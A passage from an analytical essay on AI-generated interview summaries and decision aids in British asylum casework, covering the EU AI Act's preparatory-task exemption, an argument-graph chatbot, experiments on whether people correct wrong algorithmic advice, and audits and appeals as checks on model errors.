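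The search tool gets even less scrutiny. Electronic Immigration Network reports that testing of the tool had stopped by August 2026. The country notes summarise longer reports, so an error can enter when someone writes the note and again when the model condenses it. The Home Office's *Asylum*, an earlier ministerial answer, states that the system logs every question officials ask and that auditors can examine the log. The log would at least let an auditor see whether an official asked about the treatment of a religious minority or only about crime.

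It is also unclear whether the tools save time in practice. The campaigners calculate that officials made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Many other things could have caused this, such as staffing or the mix of cases, so the summaries may not have slowed anyone down. Even so, the figures show that saving 23 minutes at one step doesn't guarantee faster decisions.

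### The EU's AI Act and its exemption for preparatory work

The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, requires human review for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. These include helping authorities examine asylum applications and judge how reliable the evidence is, and helping courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case.

A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it, and they must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The authority that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence and power to do it, and must tell the people affected that it is using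 a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

But a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision, and it meets one of several conditions. One condition is that the system only performs a preparatory task. According to the Act's preamble, such tasks include indexing, searching and translating documents, and should have very little effect on the later assessment. A supplier that relies on this exemption must document why and register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

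An index of a transcript would probably qualify. A summary is harder to classify because it is preparatory in the sense that it comes before the assessment, but it can determine the outcome by leaving out one remark. A supplier could argue that the summary has no material influence because officials have a duty to read the transcript, and a critic could cite the 23 minutes in response. "Material influence" is itself open-textured, and the supplier is the first to decide what it covers.

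The high-risk rules were due to apply to these uses from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027. The postponement takes effect only once both sides formally adopt it, so anyone relying on the later date should check that they have.

### Leaving only the facts to the model

Another approach is to give the model less to do, so there is less to review. ACME, the Bologna project's chatbot for asylum seekers, uses a language model only to match what a person writes to a fixed list of facts. A program then determines which form of protection the person can claim by following an argument graph, which links each possible conclusion to facts that support it and facts that defeat it.

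The graph helps a reviewer because the same facts always lead to the same answer, and an official can see which fact was responsible. Unlike a free-form summary, the graph also lists the facts that each conclusion depends on, so a program can detect that one is missing and ask about it. For example, if one of the listed facts is whether the police refused to help, the program can ask this of every applicant who mentions a private persecutor.

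The model can still match a statement to the wrong entry on the list. Someone who writes that the police "laughed at people like us" may be describing a refusal of protection because of her religion, or merely rudeness. Once the model has picked an entry, the graph treats it as certain.

ACME's developers compared its answers with those of experts on ten cases. A perfect result on ten cases would be weak evidence, because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If the graph's designers had the same kinds of cases in mind as the experts, agreement mainly shows that they transferred the experts' reasoning to the graph without mistakes. This is worth checking, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle a case they did not foresee.

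Suppose the graph has an entry for persecution by the state because of religion and another for threats from a private person, but none for a state that withholds protection because of religion. The woman with the creditor then fits only the second entry, and the program rejects her claim every time. A person applying the Convention could notice that her case doesn't belong there, as Hart thought a judge must do with a vehicle nobody had imagined. The program can't report this unless someone has let it answer that no entry fits.

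### Whether people correct wrong advice

All of these arrangements rely on a person to catch the model's errors. Experiments suggest that people don't blindly follow advice from algorithms, but they don't reliably correct it when it is wrong.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This eases the worry that people trust machines blindly, but it does not show that officials catch mistakes, since people may trust a mistaken expert too. The researchers ran the civil servants' experiment shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually wary.

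In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment before deciding about bail. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the assessments did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm on its own did worse than the judge. It is harder for a judge to disagree with a summary that replaces part of the file than with a bail assessment, which only puts a few numbers next to it.

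Explanations alone do not stop people from accepting a model's wrong answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help. When the AI explained its recommendations, people accepted them more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

Making people think first works somewhat better. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. Together, these measures reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they liked the most effective designs least.

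None of these experiments gave an official a fluent summary with one decisive fact missing, so they don't provide a value for c in the formula above. The Home Office could estimate c by having officials decide closed cases for practice, some with a summary from which a researcher had removed a decisive fact, and measuring the proportion of officials who find that fact in the transcript. No applicant would be at risk. Officials who know it is an exercise will probably read more carefully than usual, so the estimate would be on the high side.

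### Reasons for each element, and rival readings

Many proposals would have the model give a finding and a reason for each element, as the logic tree for German hate speech does. This helps a reviewer locate errors, because they can check a claim such as "the police would protect her". But Bansal's result suggests that a well-written reason can also make a wrong finding more persuasive. Each finding should therefore cite the passages it relies on and state what the model looked for and did not find. A careful official would check the transcript after reading "No mention of contact with the police", but not if the finding merely omitted the subject.

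The reasons a model gives can also hide the fact that there was a choice to make. Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate this with Judge Newsom's question about whether installing a trampoline is landscaping. A person who asks a model this question assumes that it has a single correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics dispute the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the first is also doubtful, because "landscaping" has several legitimate readings. A chatbot that answers "yes" with a tidy explanation has picked one of these readings, but its explanation reads like a statement of fact.

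They say that a confident answer of this kind leaves out readings the user might have preferred and makes a borderline case look clear. They describe a similar problem with the US tax authority's online assistant, which asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on its answer and learn only later that courts disagree.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the software show several readings side by side, with brief reasons for each and a note of where they differ. An official deciding the asylum claim of a young man who resisted a gang might see UNHCR's reading of "particular social group" next to the stricter American one. This would be useful where the law is unsettled. Where a higher court has already chosen between the two readings, showing both could lead the official to apply the wrong one. A model can also always produce a second reading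 on request, even when no competent lawyer would take it seriously. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test whether people who see several readings decide better.

They also describe a way to pick out the cases that need human review. A content moderation system judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, it passes the case to the people who write the policy. The method carries over well to legal tests because models are certainly sensitive to wording. However, it will miss many hard cases, since a model can give the same verdict under every paraphrase on a question that divided appeals judges. Matching verdicts are therefore not a reason to skip human review.

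### Recording a human view first

An official who writes down a provisional view before seeing the model's proposal can't simply adopt the proposal, and the record will show any later change of mind. Buçinca's experiment gives this safeguard some support.

Having officials form their own view before they see the model's output works better for proposed findings and outcomes than for summaries. An official would have to read the transcript to form a view before seeing a summary, and then the summary would no longer save much time. A compromise would be to withhold the summary in a random tenth of cases. If a summary saves 23 minutes, this would add an average of 2.3 minutes per case. It would also create a permanent comparison group. If officials without summaries granted protection more often in similar cases, the summaries might be omitting facts that help applicants.

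The quality of human review depends on the reviewer's experience. Electronic Immigration Network reports inspectors' findings that 882 asylum officials left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, and that those who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months. An official who has never worked without the summary tool may not know what a good summary should contain. New officials also have the most to gain from a quick overview, so the people keenest to use the summaries may also be the least able to correct them.

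### Audits and appeals

A random audit can measure a model's error rate without relying on officials to notice the errors. The auditor should read the transcript and list the decisive facts before opening the summary, because someone who reads the summary first may overlook the facts it omits. Under the British marking scheme, the audit would also have to allow a summary to fail for omitting a decisive fact.

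Even a good audit can miss a rare type of error. If one summary in 100 mishandles a certain kind of claim, a random sample of 203 summaries has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰³) of containing no such errors, and will usually contain only a few. Audits should include extra cases from small groups, such as applicants from countries with few claims, and report the results for those groups separately. The Home Office acknowledged that its pilot of the summaries was too small to test for differences in outcome across all kinds of applicants.

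One advantage of an appeal is that it involves the applicant, who knows what the summary left out. In Britain, a refused applicant can ordinarily appeal to a judge-led tribunal, where she can describe the police officer's insult again. But she doesn't know that a model summarized her interview, and she can't see the summary. Illingworth points out that applicants may correct the record of the interview, so it is odd that they may not correct the summary, which the official reads first. Showing applicants the summary before the decision would cost less than an appeal and would let them point out some of the omissions, though those without a lawyer or good English would benefit least.

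Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, since nobody who is wrongly granted protection appeals. And each appeal corrects a single case, unless someone traces the error to the summary and tells the people who run the tool. The inspectors found that the British asylum system often put productivity ahead of learning from outcomes. Officials leave after about 11 months, so the one who refused the woman may be gone before the tribunal hears her appeal.
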